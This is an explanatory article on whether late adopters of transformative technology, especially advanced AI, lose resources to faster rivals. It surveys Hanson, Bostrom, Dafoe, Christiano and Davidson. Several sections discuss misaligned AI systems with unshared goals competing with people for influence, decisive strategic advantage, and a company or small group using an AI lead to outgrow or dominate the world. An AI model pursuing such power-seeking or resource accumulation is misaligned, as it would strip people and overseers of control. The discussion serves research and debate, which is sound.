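# Do slow adopters of transformative technology lose resources to faster rivals?

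## What it means to adopt late and to lose resources

A transformative technology is one that changes the growth rate or the reach of a whole economy. Farming and later industry did this, and some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may do it again. No such technology has reached everyone at once. Writers on economic growth and space settlement disagree about whether late adopters lose out to early ones, partly because they consider different kinds of loss.

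*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models the effect of adopting advanced AI late. It assumes that automation spreads through the leading economies over 15 years, that a fully automated economy grows at about 18% a year, and that low- and middle-income countries other than China follow the same path ten years behind. In this model, average income in those countries after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. Most of that gap comes from compounding, because an economy growing at 18% a year multiplies its output about fivefold in a decade. The late countries still end up richer than they began. These assumptions are aggressive, and Coefficient Giving concedes that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to growth.

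A civilisation might launch its first probes towards other stars after a rival has launched its own. It can keep its sun and planets, and its people may live as well as ever, but the rival will own any previously unowned stars that its probes reach first. The late country can hope to make up lost income by growing faster later, whereas the late civilisation would not get those stars back even if it copied the rival's probes exactly.

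### Who is slow, and why

A slow adopter is a state, firm, group or civilisation that adopts a technology later than its rivals or never, by choice or not. One that eventually adopts is a latecomer, and one that never does is a holdout. The adoption lag is the time between the leader reaching a given intensity of use and a follower reaching the same intensity.

The words "equally intensive" matter because a technology can arrive in a country long before it is widely used there. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo at the World Intellectual Property Organization, estimates the spread of 31 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries, treating arrival and use separately. The delay before a technology arrived fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, yet developing economies used the technologies they had adopted only about 53% as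 intensively as advanced economies did. Researchers measure a country's lag in use by how many years earlier the United States had reached the same level. Vietnam had as many personal computers per head in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so its lag was 14 years.

Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found the same split between rich and poor countries over the long run. Arrival times converged while intensity of use diverged, and the divergence in intensity accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century. Fink and colleagues see signs of convergence in use for technologies newer than 2000. Latecomers and holdouts are, however, harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post, pointed out that many followers never completed the adoption curve,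 and that electrification remains incomplete across much of the world.

Three quite different things make an actor slow, and they often occur together.

Inability is the most common explanation for late adoption in the economic literature. The World Bank, in *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), says many developing countries lack power, internet access, data, skills and institutions. Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, argue that catching up depends less on access to AI than on the ability to use new knowledge productively.

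Inability also covers cases where a technology is available but unprofitable to use. In a stylised example from Coefficient Giving, a robot costs $50,000 a year to run and replaces one worker. In Seattle the worker costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. Employers there wait until machines get cheaper, and how long they wait depends on the ratio of machine cost to labour cost and how fast machine costs fall. If the ratio is ten times worse than in the leading economy and machine costs halve every three years, the poorer country needs a little over three halvings, or about ten years. A rival can also prevent a country from adopting a technology, as the United States and its allies have tried to do with export controls on AI chips.

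An actor may also adopt late out of caution, when it could adopt now but prefers to let others find the dangers first. Such an actor may well be rich. Coefficient Giving considers a future in which strong governments and unions in wealthy countries hold AI back while countries with weaker regulators go ahead, though it thinks competition between the United States, China and Europe makes this unlikely. A country that leads in invention may not lead in use, either. In Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, which measures the share of working-age people who use generative AI, the United States ranks only 21st, at 31.3%, against 70.1% for the United Arab Emirates. The share is 27.5% in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South, and the gap is widening. However, these figures count people who have used a product and don't measure how much of an economy runs on it.

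The last cause is a preference for spending resources on things other than growth. A society may want leisure, untouched land, or people in jobs that machines could do. A spacefaring civilisation may prefer to live well around each star it reaches and put little of that star's energy into the next launch. Such actors may have the skill to adopt the technology and no fear of it.

The reason an actor adopts slowly affects how it can respond when a faster rival becomes a threat. A cautious actor can decide to speed up, but one that lacks electricity cannot, however alarmed it becomes. An actor that is slow because of its values can also speed up, but only by compromising some of those values.

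### What there is to lose

"Losing to a faster rival" can describe three outcomes. An outcompeted actor ends up with a small share of the total. An absorbed actor merges into the faster one or comes under its rule. A displaced actor loses its land, resources or life. The same actor can experience more than one of these. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, by Coefficient Giving's figures. Mali seems to have fallen behind through slow growth, but France also ruled it as a colony until 1960, so the widening gap can't be attributed to slow adoption alone.

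A late adopter can lose resources in three ways, which are distinct from the kinds of resource at stake. Share loss means holding a smaller fraction of the total, which can happen even while the adopter grows richer every year. Loss of holdings means losing something it already owned, such as a territory, a factory or a mine. Loss of access to unclaimed resources means that someone else takes possession of what nobody owned before. This last kind of loss does not appear in the late adopter's accounts, because the resources were never on its books.

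Unclaimed resources need separate treatment because they are so large and because losing them may be permanent. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose one country, ahead in technology, produces 90% of world output. If it claims no new resources, its growth will eventually stop when it reaches the limits of technology, and the others will catch up. If it claims 90% of the solar system's resources while it is ahead, the others will still produce only a tenth of total output even if they fully match its technology. Forethought leaves open whether a country could claim a larger share of resources than its share of output.

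### Growing richer while the share shrinks

Share loss is the least intuitive of these, and a calculation makes it clearer. Two economies each start with an output of 1. One grows at 2% a year and the other at 10%, for 50 years. They do not trade with each other or take anything from each other.

| Year | Output of slower economy | Output of faster economy | Slower economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
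| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 32% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 18% |
| 30 | 1.8 | 17.4 | 9% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 45.3 | 5% |
| 50 | 2.7 | 117.4 | 2% |

The slower economy grows every year and ends up about 2.7 times richer than it began. If its population has not changed, the average person is also about 2.7 times richer. But its share has fallen from half to about a fiftieth. If it adopts the faster economy's methods in year 10 and grows at 10% from then on, its share stays at 32%. To get back to half, it would have to grow faster than the leader for a while.

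Someone who cares about living standards can reasonably say that the slower economy has lost nothing, because access to food, medicine and housing depends on the absolute level of income, which has risen. Trade could improve living standards further, because a faster neighbour may sell cheap versions of goods that the slower economy could never have made.

The case for calling it a loss is that some things, such as security and bidding power, depend on relative size. If both economies spend 2% of output on defence, they start with equal budgets, but after 50 years the faster one outspends the slower by about 44 to 1. Where supply is fixed, as with a particular mineral deposit or stretch of coast, the slower economy can buy less with 2.7 times its starting money when the other bidder has 117 times as much as it started with. Influence may also depend on relative size. Coefficient Giving, which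 mostly argues from absolute income, allows that whoever is ahead at the end of a period of explosive growth "may get to write the rules of everything after".

How much a smaller share matters depends largely on what the slow adopter wants. A community that wants a decent life for its own members, and can count on being left alone, has little reason to mind holding 2% of a much larger world. If it wants a good part of all resources to go to some purpose of its own, it has lost nearly everything it hoped for, even though its own wealth has almost tripled. The first case depends heavily on the community being left alone, since losing share can be the first step towards losing holdings too.

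### When the growth rate itself rises

Both economies in the table grow exponentially, meaning each grows by a fixed percentage every year and so doubles at regular intervals. The gap opens only because their percentages differ. When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. In Forethought's example, an American economy eight times the size of the British one stays eight times the size, however long both grow.

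In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. AI might produce this through a feedback loop in which output pays for machines that can do the work of people, and those machines produce more output to pay for more machines. Forethought thinks this is likely once AI can replace both mental and physical labour, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant acceleration.

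Under superexponential growth, a fixed delay leaves a follower further and further behind in output. A follower exactly ten years behind has the output that the leader had ten years ago, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.2 if it has been growing at 2% a year, 2.6 at 10%, and a little over 5 at 18%. The gap widens even though the follower repeats the leader's path exactly. Coefficient Giving compares this to a bicycle race, in which a rider thirty seconds behind on the flat falls further back in metres when the leader starts downhill. The comparison holds only while the lag in years stays the same, and whether it would is one of the main points in dispute.

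At the extreme, a lead might become what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages great enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what counts as decisive changes over time, since a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

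Writers have taken five main positions on whether slow adopters lose resources to faster rivals. The displacement view is that people who adopt a new way of producing things crowd out those who keep to the old one, as farmers crowded out foragers. A second group holds that a leader could come to produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing faster, without taking anything from anyone. Believers in catch-up reply that latecomers can grow faster than the leader once they start, because they can copy what the leader had to discover. The secure-holdings view is that law, defence and distance can let slow adopters keep what they own even as their share of the total shrinks. The fifth position is that rivals can agree to go slowly together, so that caution puts none of them at a disadvantage.

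## The view that fast adopters displace slow ones

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has contributed most to the displacement view. He divides human history into a few long eras of fairly steady growth, separated by short periods in which growth sped up enormously. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he compares the eras by doubling time, which is how long the human economy took to double. For early eras, he uses population to measure the economy, because most people lived near subsistence and extra output mostly meant extra people.

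| Era | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over previous era | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million years ago | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 10,000 years ago | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | a few centuries ago | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Each switch to a new economy took less time than the old one needed to double. Farming took over within a few millennia, although the foraging economy needed 250,000 years to double. Anyone who kept to the old methods therefore saw almost no growth while the new economy expanded.

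Hanson thinks another such jump is possible. If growth sped up by the same factors as before, today's 15-year doubling time would fall to between three weeks and three months. His article gives a week to a month, which is faster than his factors imply. He argues that the most likely cause is a machine that can do human mental work, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement confined to one small sector could speed up the whole economy so much. He expects the first such machines to be brain emulations, or "ems", which are scans of particular human brains that run as software and that their owners can copy cheaply.

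In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson claims that people who quickly took up each new way of life "displaced and dominated" those who continued with the old one. He expects the same to happen to people who resist the next era's methods.

Part of this claim follows from growth rates alone. If 1% of people farm and 99% forage, and each group grows at the rate Hanson gives for its era, the farmers will match the foragers in number after about 6,000 years, while the number of foragers rises by less than 2%. No forager has to lose any land for this to happen. The stronger claim, that farmers displaced foragers, is true only if both groups wanted the same land and the farmers could take it. Hanson says farmers had an advantage in war, partly because they lived more densely.

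Hanson's account of the winners and losers is milder than the word "dominated" suggests. He thinks each transition spread its gains more widely than the one before, because laggards got better at copying and economies came to depend more on specialised trade. Many of the new farmers were foragers who had switched. He expects ems to break this trend, since most would be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. In his main scenario, ordinary people are outcompeted and have a far smaller share of influence over the world, but they keep their lives and property and could live comfortably on investments in the em economy.

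The forecast rests on only two past speed-ups, farming and industry, and the growth figures for the distant past are rough reconstructions. Hanson writes that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, and equally foolish to ignore the patterns there are. Doubling times can show that new economies outgrew old ones, but not whether the people in the old economies died, moved or joined the new ones.

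### The selection argument

The displacement view can do without Hanson's numbers. It can rest on a selection effect, which is a change in who is present that comes from some types multiplying or advancing faster than others, whatever anyone intends. The argument has six premises:

1. Actors differ in how quickly they adopt new technology.
2. Adopting quickly brings resources.
3. Those resources bring further speed.
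4. Slow actors stay slow, and so do their successors.
5. No authority stops the process.
6. The process runs for long enough.

If all six are true, fast adopters will eventually hold nearly everything, even if none of them is greedy or hostile and the slow actors make no mistakes by their own standards.

The argument depends on differences in speed because selection requires variation. If every country adopted a technology on the same day and used it equally well, output would rise everywhere, but each country's share would stay the same.

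Adopting quickly also does not always bring resources. Followers can buy the version that works after pioneers have paid for the failed designs. An employer in Coefficient Giving's Lilongwe example would lose money by adopting early. When early adoption usually loses money, selection favours actors who wait for the right moment, and they may not be the fastest.

Suppose instead that faster adoption brings resources, but those resources don't make the adopter any faster, so the gain happens only once. If one of two equal economies adopts a technology that doubles its output, and nothing else follows, its share of total output rises from a half to two-thirds and stays there. The slow economy's share falls from a half to a third, which may matter a good deal, but it doesn't keep falling toward zero. The gap keeps growing only if the leader turns its gains into more machines, research or territory.

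An authority could stop the process by taxing the fastest growers, limiting what they may build or sharing out the proceeds. Hanson doubts that this would work with ems. He argues that without harsh worldwide enforcement, the potential wealth would quickly create a black market. Even an authority that governs most of the world might fail, since a region outside its control could start small and outgrow the rest.

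How long fast adopters take to displace slow ones depends on how much faster they grow. If they begin with 1% of all resources and grow by 1% a year relative to everyone else, they hold only about 1.6% after 50 years and need more than 900 years to reach 99%. If they grow by 5% a year relative to everyone else, they need fewer than 190 years. A war or a disaster could interrupt the process, and so could technological maturity, the state in which nearly all feasible technology has been found and no one can gain a further technical lead. The leaders would still keep any territory they had claimed by then.

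Even when every premise holds, the conclusion is only about shares. Displacement also requires that fast actors want what slow actors own and can get it by purchase, political pressure or force. Farmers wanted foragers' land because farming needed land. It is harder to say what fast actors in an advanced AI economy would want from their slower neighbours, and whether those neighbours could refuse.

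The remaining premise, that slow actors stay slow, is probably the most disputed of the six. Two writers have given quite different accounts of why it might or might not hold.

### Competing away what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies selection to traits as well as technologies. He considers a future in which minds run on computers and can copy and redesign themselves, so they could evolve very quickly. He worries that some of the traits people value most would put those who have them at a disadvantage.

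In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software modules, because the modules do each task better. Eventually the economy is full of intelligent activity, but no one in it is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but give up play, humour, art and friendship to spend more time working. Bostrom notes that evolution may have given people some of these pleasures because they were useful at the time. For example, a lavish display can prove its maker's health or skill because a weaker rival could not produce it. If future minds can prove their quality with less effort, such displays will no longer be worth the resources they take.

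A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to displace another. For example, two groups of minds might start out equal. One reinvests everything it earns and doubles each period. The other spends a tenth of its earnings on things it enjoys for their own sake, so it grows by 90% each period. After 50 periods, the second group is about 8% of the size of the first. After 100 periods, it holds less than 1% of the total, although it has grown enormously in absolute terms. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks an em economy might, 100 periods would take a little over eight years.

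The argument assumes that no authority stops the process, and Bostrom's remedy is to create one. He argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss, by changing which traits help their owners prosper. This would require what he calls a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, so the remedy has its own dangers. Bostrom presents his scenarios as possibilities to guard against, without claiming that they are the likely outcome.

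His argument works best for traits that their owners cannot put aside for a time. In the example, the second group falls behind because it spends a tenth of its earnings in every period, but it could instead reinvest everything for 100 periods and enjoy itself afterwards. Carl Shulman has made a similar reply to Hanson's model of a race to colonise space. A group could perhaps postpone its love of art in this way. Consciousness is a harder case, because a mind that gave it up to compete might no longer want it back, or might no longer be able to want anything.

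### Competition that forces adoption

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), explains why actors may not be free to remain slow adopters. Technological determinism is roughly the claim that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's work, but Dafoe tries to develop a defensible version of the claim.

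He calls his version "military–economic adaptationism". Societies make different choices about which technologies to use and how to organise themselves around them, but they also compete with each other. A society that rejects a useful weapon is more likely to lose a war, and one that rejects a productive machine is more likely to lose trade and tax revenue. Over time, most of the societies that remain are those that adopted the technology, either by choice early on or after seeing what was happening to the others.

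Dafoe still allows some room for choice. He argues that determinists and their opponents can both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one town or one invention will find people arguing about a technology and changing its design, while someone who studies many competing states over centuries may find that most of those local differences have disappeared. On this account, the room for choice also depends on how strong the competition is, so a society with no dangerous neighbours can turn down a weapon for a long time.

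Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad tested part of this mechanism in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that governments adopt technology partly to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. Their data include more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty important technologies between 1820 and 2009. They found that adoption came in worldwide waves, even after they controlled for lasting differences between countries and between technologies. They also found that adoption was faster when power was spread among several states than when a few held most of it.

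That finding supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry puts pressure on states to adopt. It is weaker evidence for displacement, because a study of adoption rates does not track what happened to states that failed to adopt. It also raises a difficulty for the selection argument. If states adopt faster when they feel threatened by rivals, many slow adopters will not stay slow.

Defenders of the displacement view can accept this and still argue that when a society adopts a technology under threat, its people and territory may survive while the way of life it wanted to protect does not. Those who objected to the technology then lose whether or not their society adopts it. The states most likely to lose their land or independence are those that see the threat but cannot respond.

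### Copying a faster rival

The most direct challenge to the premise that slow adopters stay slow comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a world in which people and AI systems with their own goals each control some of the resources. The assumption is that, for any strategy such an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. "Stealing" here means imitation.

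The idea supports an argument by another AI researcher, Jessica Taylor. Suppose AI systems with goals that no person shares control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI systems have. If every group can do whatever the AI systems can, there is no reason to expect the AI systems to end up with more than any one group, so people should keep about 99% of the total.

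The same reasoning applies to slow adopters generally. If a rival gets ahead by reinvesting all its profits or automating its factories, a slow adopter can do the same. It can then use what it gains for its own purposes, including those that made it slow to begin with. Selection would therefore favour certain behaviour during the contest without favouring any particular set of values in the end.

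Christiano assumes this view for the sake of argument and lists many ways it could be false. Several come from differences in what the actors want. It is easier to build an AI system or a company that pursues a goal anyone can check, such as profit, than one that pursues something vague, such as a good society. Simple goals are also easier for allies to agree on. An actor with complicated goals may therefore be slower to delegate work to machines, even if it can buy the same machines as its rival.

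Unlike an AI system, people also have to stay alive and keep their judgement intact to decide later what they want. In a conflict fought with engineered diseases and very persuasive propaganda, they might have to live in sealed shelters and limit their contact with the outside world. An AI system could put the same effort into gaining resources.

In the discussion below Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised further objections, including that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. The owner's mistakes will hold back a helpful AI system that does only what its owner approves of, but not a rival system with no owner to satisfy. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't have to understand the strategy, and can ask the system to make money and keep the owner in control of it, leaving the system to work out which resources are worth having. Dai answered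 that this was a much broader instruction than the ones Christiano had relied on when he argued that such systems would be safe. They did not settle the matter, which for a slow adopter is whether it can trust a machine to compete on its behalf without checking each step.

Christiano and Dai also disagreed about patience. An actor that cares mostly about the near future will spend resources that a patient rival would invest. Christiano thought this might give the rival a one-time advantage but would not affect the rest of the argument. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of the value of the future, if on reflection they would have wanted to be more patient. Christiano agreed that people might waste their opportunities, and worried in particular that some would hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

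Dai's objection about risk applies most directly to actors that are slow because they are cautious. Taylor's argument holds only if rivals compete over a fixed total, so that one side gains whatever the other loses. In a technological race, however, both sides can lose everything. Dai illustrates the problem with a small game between a cautious player and a reckless one.

Each player values its own victory at 3 and the ruin of both at 0. The cautious player values a rival's victory at 2, while the reckless player values it at 0. The cautious player moves first. It can concede, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If it passes, the reckless player gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

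The reckless player will press the button if it gets the chance, because it prefers a 60% chance of winning to a 50% chance. The cautious player can work this out in advance. It can expect a value of 1.2 (60% of 2) if it passes and 1.8 if it presses the button itself. It concedes because that guarantees it 2.

Both players had the same button, and the cautious one moved first. It could have copied the reckless player's strategy but was unwilling to risk ruin. The result depends on the numbers, and a cautious player that valued its rival's victory at only 1 would press the button. It also depends on the technology staying dangerous. Once someone has made it safe, the players are closer to competing over a fixed total, and caution is much less of a disadvantage.

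### What a late start changes

An actor that starts with about the same resources as its rival might overcome all of these problems. A late adopter faces a further one, because Taylor's argument compares groups with similar resources, and by the time a late adopter begins to copy, its rival is already larger. Matching the rival's growth then only preserves the late adopter's remaining share, as it did for the economy that switched methods in year 10 of the earlier example.

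The assumption's name comes from a proof in game theory with the same limit. The proof applies to games such as noughts and crosses, in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof guarantees only that the player who moves first can avoid losing.

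Some successful strategies also work only once, such as claiming a star that nobody owns.

How far a delay sets an economy back depends on how fast the leader is growing. Suppose one of two equal economies adopts a new technology a year after the other, then grows at the same rate. With a doubling time of 900 years, as in the farming era, the late economy ends up less than a tenth of 1% behind. With a doubling time of 15 years, it ends up no more than about 5% behind. If the new economy doubles every month, the leader will be about 4,000 times larger by the time the other starts. The gap could close later if the leader's growth slowed first, but until then the late economy would have a tiny fraction of the total, even if it imitated the leader perfectly.

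The selection argument therefore requires slow actors to stay slow only for several of the leader's doubling times, not permanently. In the farming era, several doublings took thousands of years, so slow actors had plenty of time to notice and learn a neighbour's methods. In an economy that doubled every month, a government that spent a year reviewing the safety of a new technology would wait through twelve doublings.

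## The view that a leader can outgrow the rest without force

The displacement view requires fast actors to want what slow actors own. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that a leading country might come to dominate the world economy without wanting anything other countries own, by growing so much faster at home that their output became negligible by comparison. Davidson calls his 2025 essay speculative, and he sets aside the possibility that other countries would use military force to stop the leader.

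### How a lead in size widens by itself

A country today can use its output to build more machines, but it can't quickly add workers. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) explains why this matters for growth. For most of the past 10,000 years, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Annual growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then only a few hundred to reach 3%. This feedback loop ended in the late nineteenth century, when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly steady rate.

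AI that could do both mental and physical work would restore the loop, with machines in place of the extra people. In the simplest version of Davidson's argument, countries don't trade with or copy one another, and each follows the same formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. The formula describes an economy whose growth rate always equals k times its current output, so an economy twice as large as another grows at twice the percentage rate, and its rate rises as it expands.

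Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start with outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Output of larger economy | Its growth rate | Output of smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2% | 1.0 | 1% | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 73% |
| 40 | 10.0 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 45 | 20.0 | 20% | 1.8 | 1.8% | 92% |
| 49 | 100.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0% | 98% |

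If both had grown at the same fixed percentage, the larger economy's share would have stayed at 67%. The smaller economy nearly doubles its output over the 49 years and keeps everything it owns, but its share falls from 33% to about 2%. Most of the change comes late. The larger economy gains 6 percentage points of share in the first twenty years and 12 in the last nine.

The two economies are on the same curve, with the smaller one 50 years behind. In Davidson's less abstract example, one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. Suppose both then speed up along the same path until output doubles every two years. The 14-year lead now spans seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times larger. Growth has to become roughly this fast before one country can produce more than 99% of the total.

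The formula is a toy model. It gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson's 2021 report describes a similar curve that fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC and reaches infinity by 2047.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes how acceleration in AI research might end. Each generation of AI helps researchers build the next one sooner, but there is probably a minimum time a generation can take. Near that minimum, progress continues at a very fast but steady percentage rate, and later levels off at an absolute limit. If economic output followed the same course, the leader's advantage would stop widening once both countries had reached top speed, and would shrink after the leader reached the limit.

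### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson tests his argument against four objections, starting with trade. The formula makes a country's growth depend only on its own output, but countries that trade heavily behave more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the rest of the world formed a trading bloc with the other 75%, the bloc would be three times as large and, under the formula, would grow three times as fast, leaving the United States behind.

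Davidson accepts the objection and changes the condition: to outgrow the rest, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. With less than half, its share would shrink towards zero without trade, so it can't insist on terms that increase that share. A country or bloc that starts above half can refuse any deal and still pull ahead.

He thinks a lead in AI might take a country past that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce a little over 70% of world output. A similar rise would take China from about 20% to two-thirds. One historical comparison is weak evidence for these numbers, especially since Britain's rise took four centuries and began at about 1%.

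A bloc of countries could pass half of world output without any such rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%. The bloc would lose its majority if even Australia, its smallest member, left.

The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The formula treats output as a single quantity, while real growth takes roads, robots, solar panels and computer chips. Companies in many countries handle different steps of chipmaking, and the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that the United States would struggle to replace. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could produce more chips.

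Davidson replies that a leader might accept this cost. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

The loss would be brief only if growth were already very fast. An economy that doubles every year recovers from a fall to a third of its former size in about 19 months, while one that grows 3% a year takes 37 years. In the example, Davidson also assumes that all economies shrink by the same proportion. If a leader with 60% of world output fell to a third of its size while the others fell only to half, its share would drop to 50% and it would lose its majority.

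### Copying the leader's discoveries

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that technology spreads from its inventors to others by sale, copying or theft (technology diffusion). China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century partly because they could adopt existing technologies.

Copying is common in AI too. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Davidson says OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce, because it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. When a company sells access to an AI system, rivals can train their own systems on its answers. Buyers can also take robots and chips apart to learn how they work.

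A government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to block many sales of advanced technology abroad, even though they would make its own country richer. An American firm that sells an advanced machine to a German firm profits from the sale. Other German firms may then learn how to make the machine, but the seller has no reason to weigh that against its profit. The American government would have to forbid the sale or make Germany pay for what its firms learn.

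It would also have to work against the way AI creates value. In Davidson's main scenario, the United States has abundant AI systems to do mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell AI services to the owners of those factories. An American AI system might direct workers in a German factory as they built the first advanced robots. Those robots, and the ones they built next, would be in Germany.

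Location does not determine who profits. If one American company controlled the best AI, it could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. American companies might also buy the factories over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything. Davidson leaves these questions open.

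He concludes that diffusion would probably prevent a country from outgrowing the rest of the world by accident. Doing so would take a large, coordinated effort, which he thinks many Americans would oppose because it would shut out other democracies and make everyone poorer for a time. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in the United States. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

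The leader would outgrow the rest "without force" only in a limited sense. It might never seize a factory or invade another country, but it would deliberately stop others from buying things they could otherwise buy.

### The danger of a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that the winners might go on to outgrow each other. If 100 people each controlled 1% of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, the majority would shrink to 14, then 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. Anyone invited to join the first bloc would have good reason to expect exclusion from a later one, and might prefer a rule that no group ever outgrows the rest.

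Davidson thinks the risk of a later split might not stop a bloc from forming. Its members might take that risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises never to split. He puts more weight on two other answers. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might never contain a smaller group with an equally strong reason to leave, and a single country's government can prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

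A commenter on the essay questioned the answer about government, arguing that a government's power to restrain a wealthy minority comes from the rest of the population. If AI concentrated wealth in very few hands, the rest might have little power left to give the government. The owners of the AI could then choose whom to include in their group, and a smaller group would find it easier to keep its technology secret.

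### Whether one company could do it

Davidson also thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which it might get by automating its own research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Since AI would eventually do far more mental work than people, the company would control almost all of the world's mental labour.

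A company that led in AI would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson estimates that the world's stock of productive capital is worth about $400 trillion, so a company spending even $1 trillion a year could not buy most of it. It would have to own machines that build more machines. If it acquired $1 trillion of this capital nine months before a rival caught up in AI, and the capital doubled every month, it would end up with $1 trillion × 2^9, or $512 trillion, which is more than the rest of the world has.

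The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson estimated that after AI matched human abilities, physical capital would at first double about once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months.

Davidson later decided that he had chosen the wrong starting point. AI might first rapidly improve its own software, giving the company far more capable systems to design its robots, and this made monthly doubling seem more plausible to him. In the online discussion of the essay, he suggested that a realistic case might involve a six-month lead, about $250 billion of capital, and doubling times that began at a month and got shorter. To pass $400 trillion, that capital would have to double almost 11 times in six months, or about once every 17 days on average. He said he would still bet against it.

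A company would have some advantages over a country, because it could coordinate its decisions more easily and refuse any sale that helped a rival copy its technology. But it would need its own government not to intervene for months while the company built industrial capacity that it could turn to military use.

### A short lead at very high speed

One critic in the same discussion thought Davidson had overstated how hard it would be to outgrow the world. The critic argued that a country as small as Israel could do it with a six-month lead in AI, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. A leader progressing 100 times faster than normal would make 50 years of ordinary progress in those six months, while leaks, spying and reverse engineering would still happen at human speed. A rival that spent several months working out how to copy a product would end up with something obsolete. Leaks would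 also become rarer, because AI systems would do most of the secret work.

Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since an engineer who starts with a finished product has more clues than one who starts with nothing. But Davidson assumed that follower countries would own strong AI or could buy it from the leader, whereas the critic expected them to rely on human engineers or much weaker AI.

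Davidson then accepted that a six-month gap might well make copying too slow while AI was improving very quickly. But he expected these improvements to run out and followers to get AI of similar quality soon afterwards. If the leader still needed many years to build its new factories and robots, the followers would have time to catch up. The critic thought the leader would build factories while AI was still improving, so it would already have more than half of the useful economy when the followers' AI caught up.

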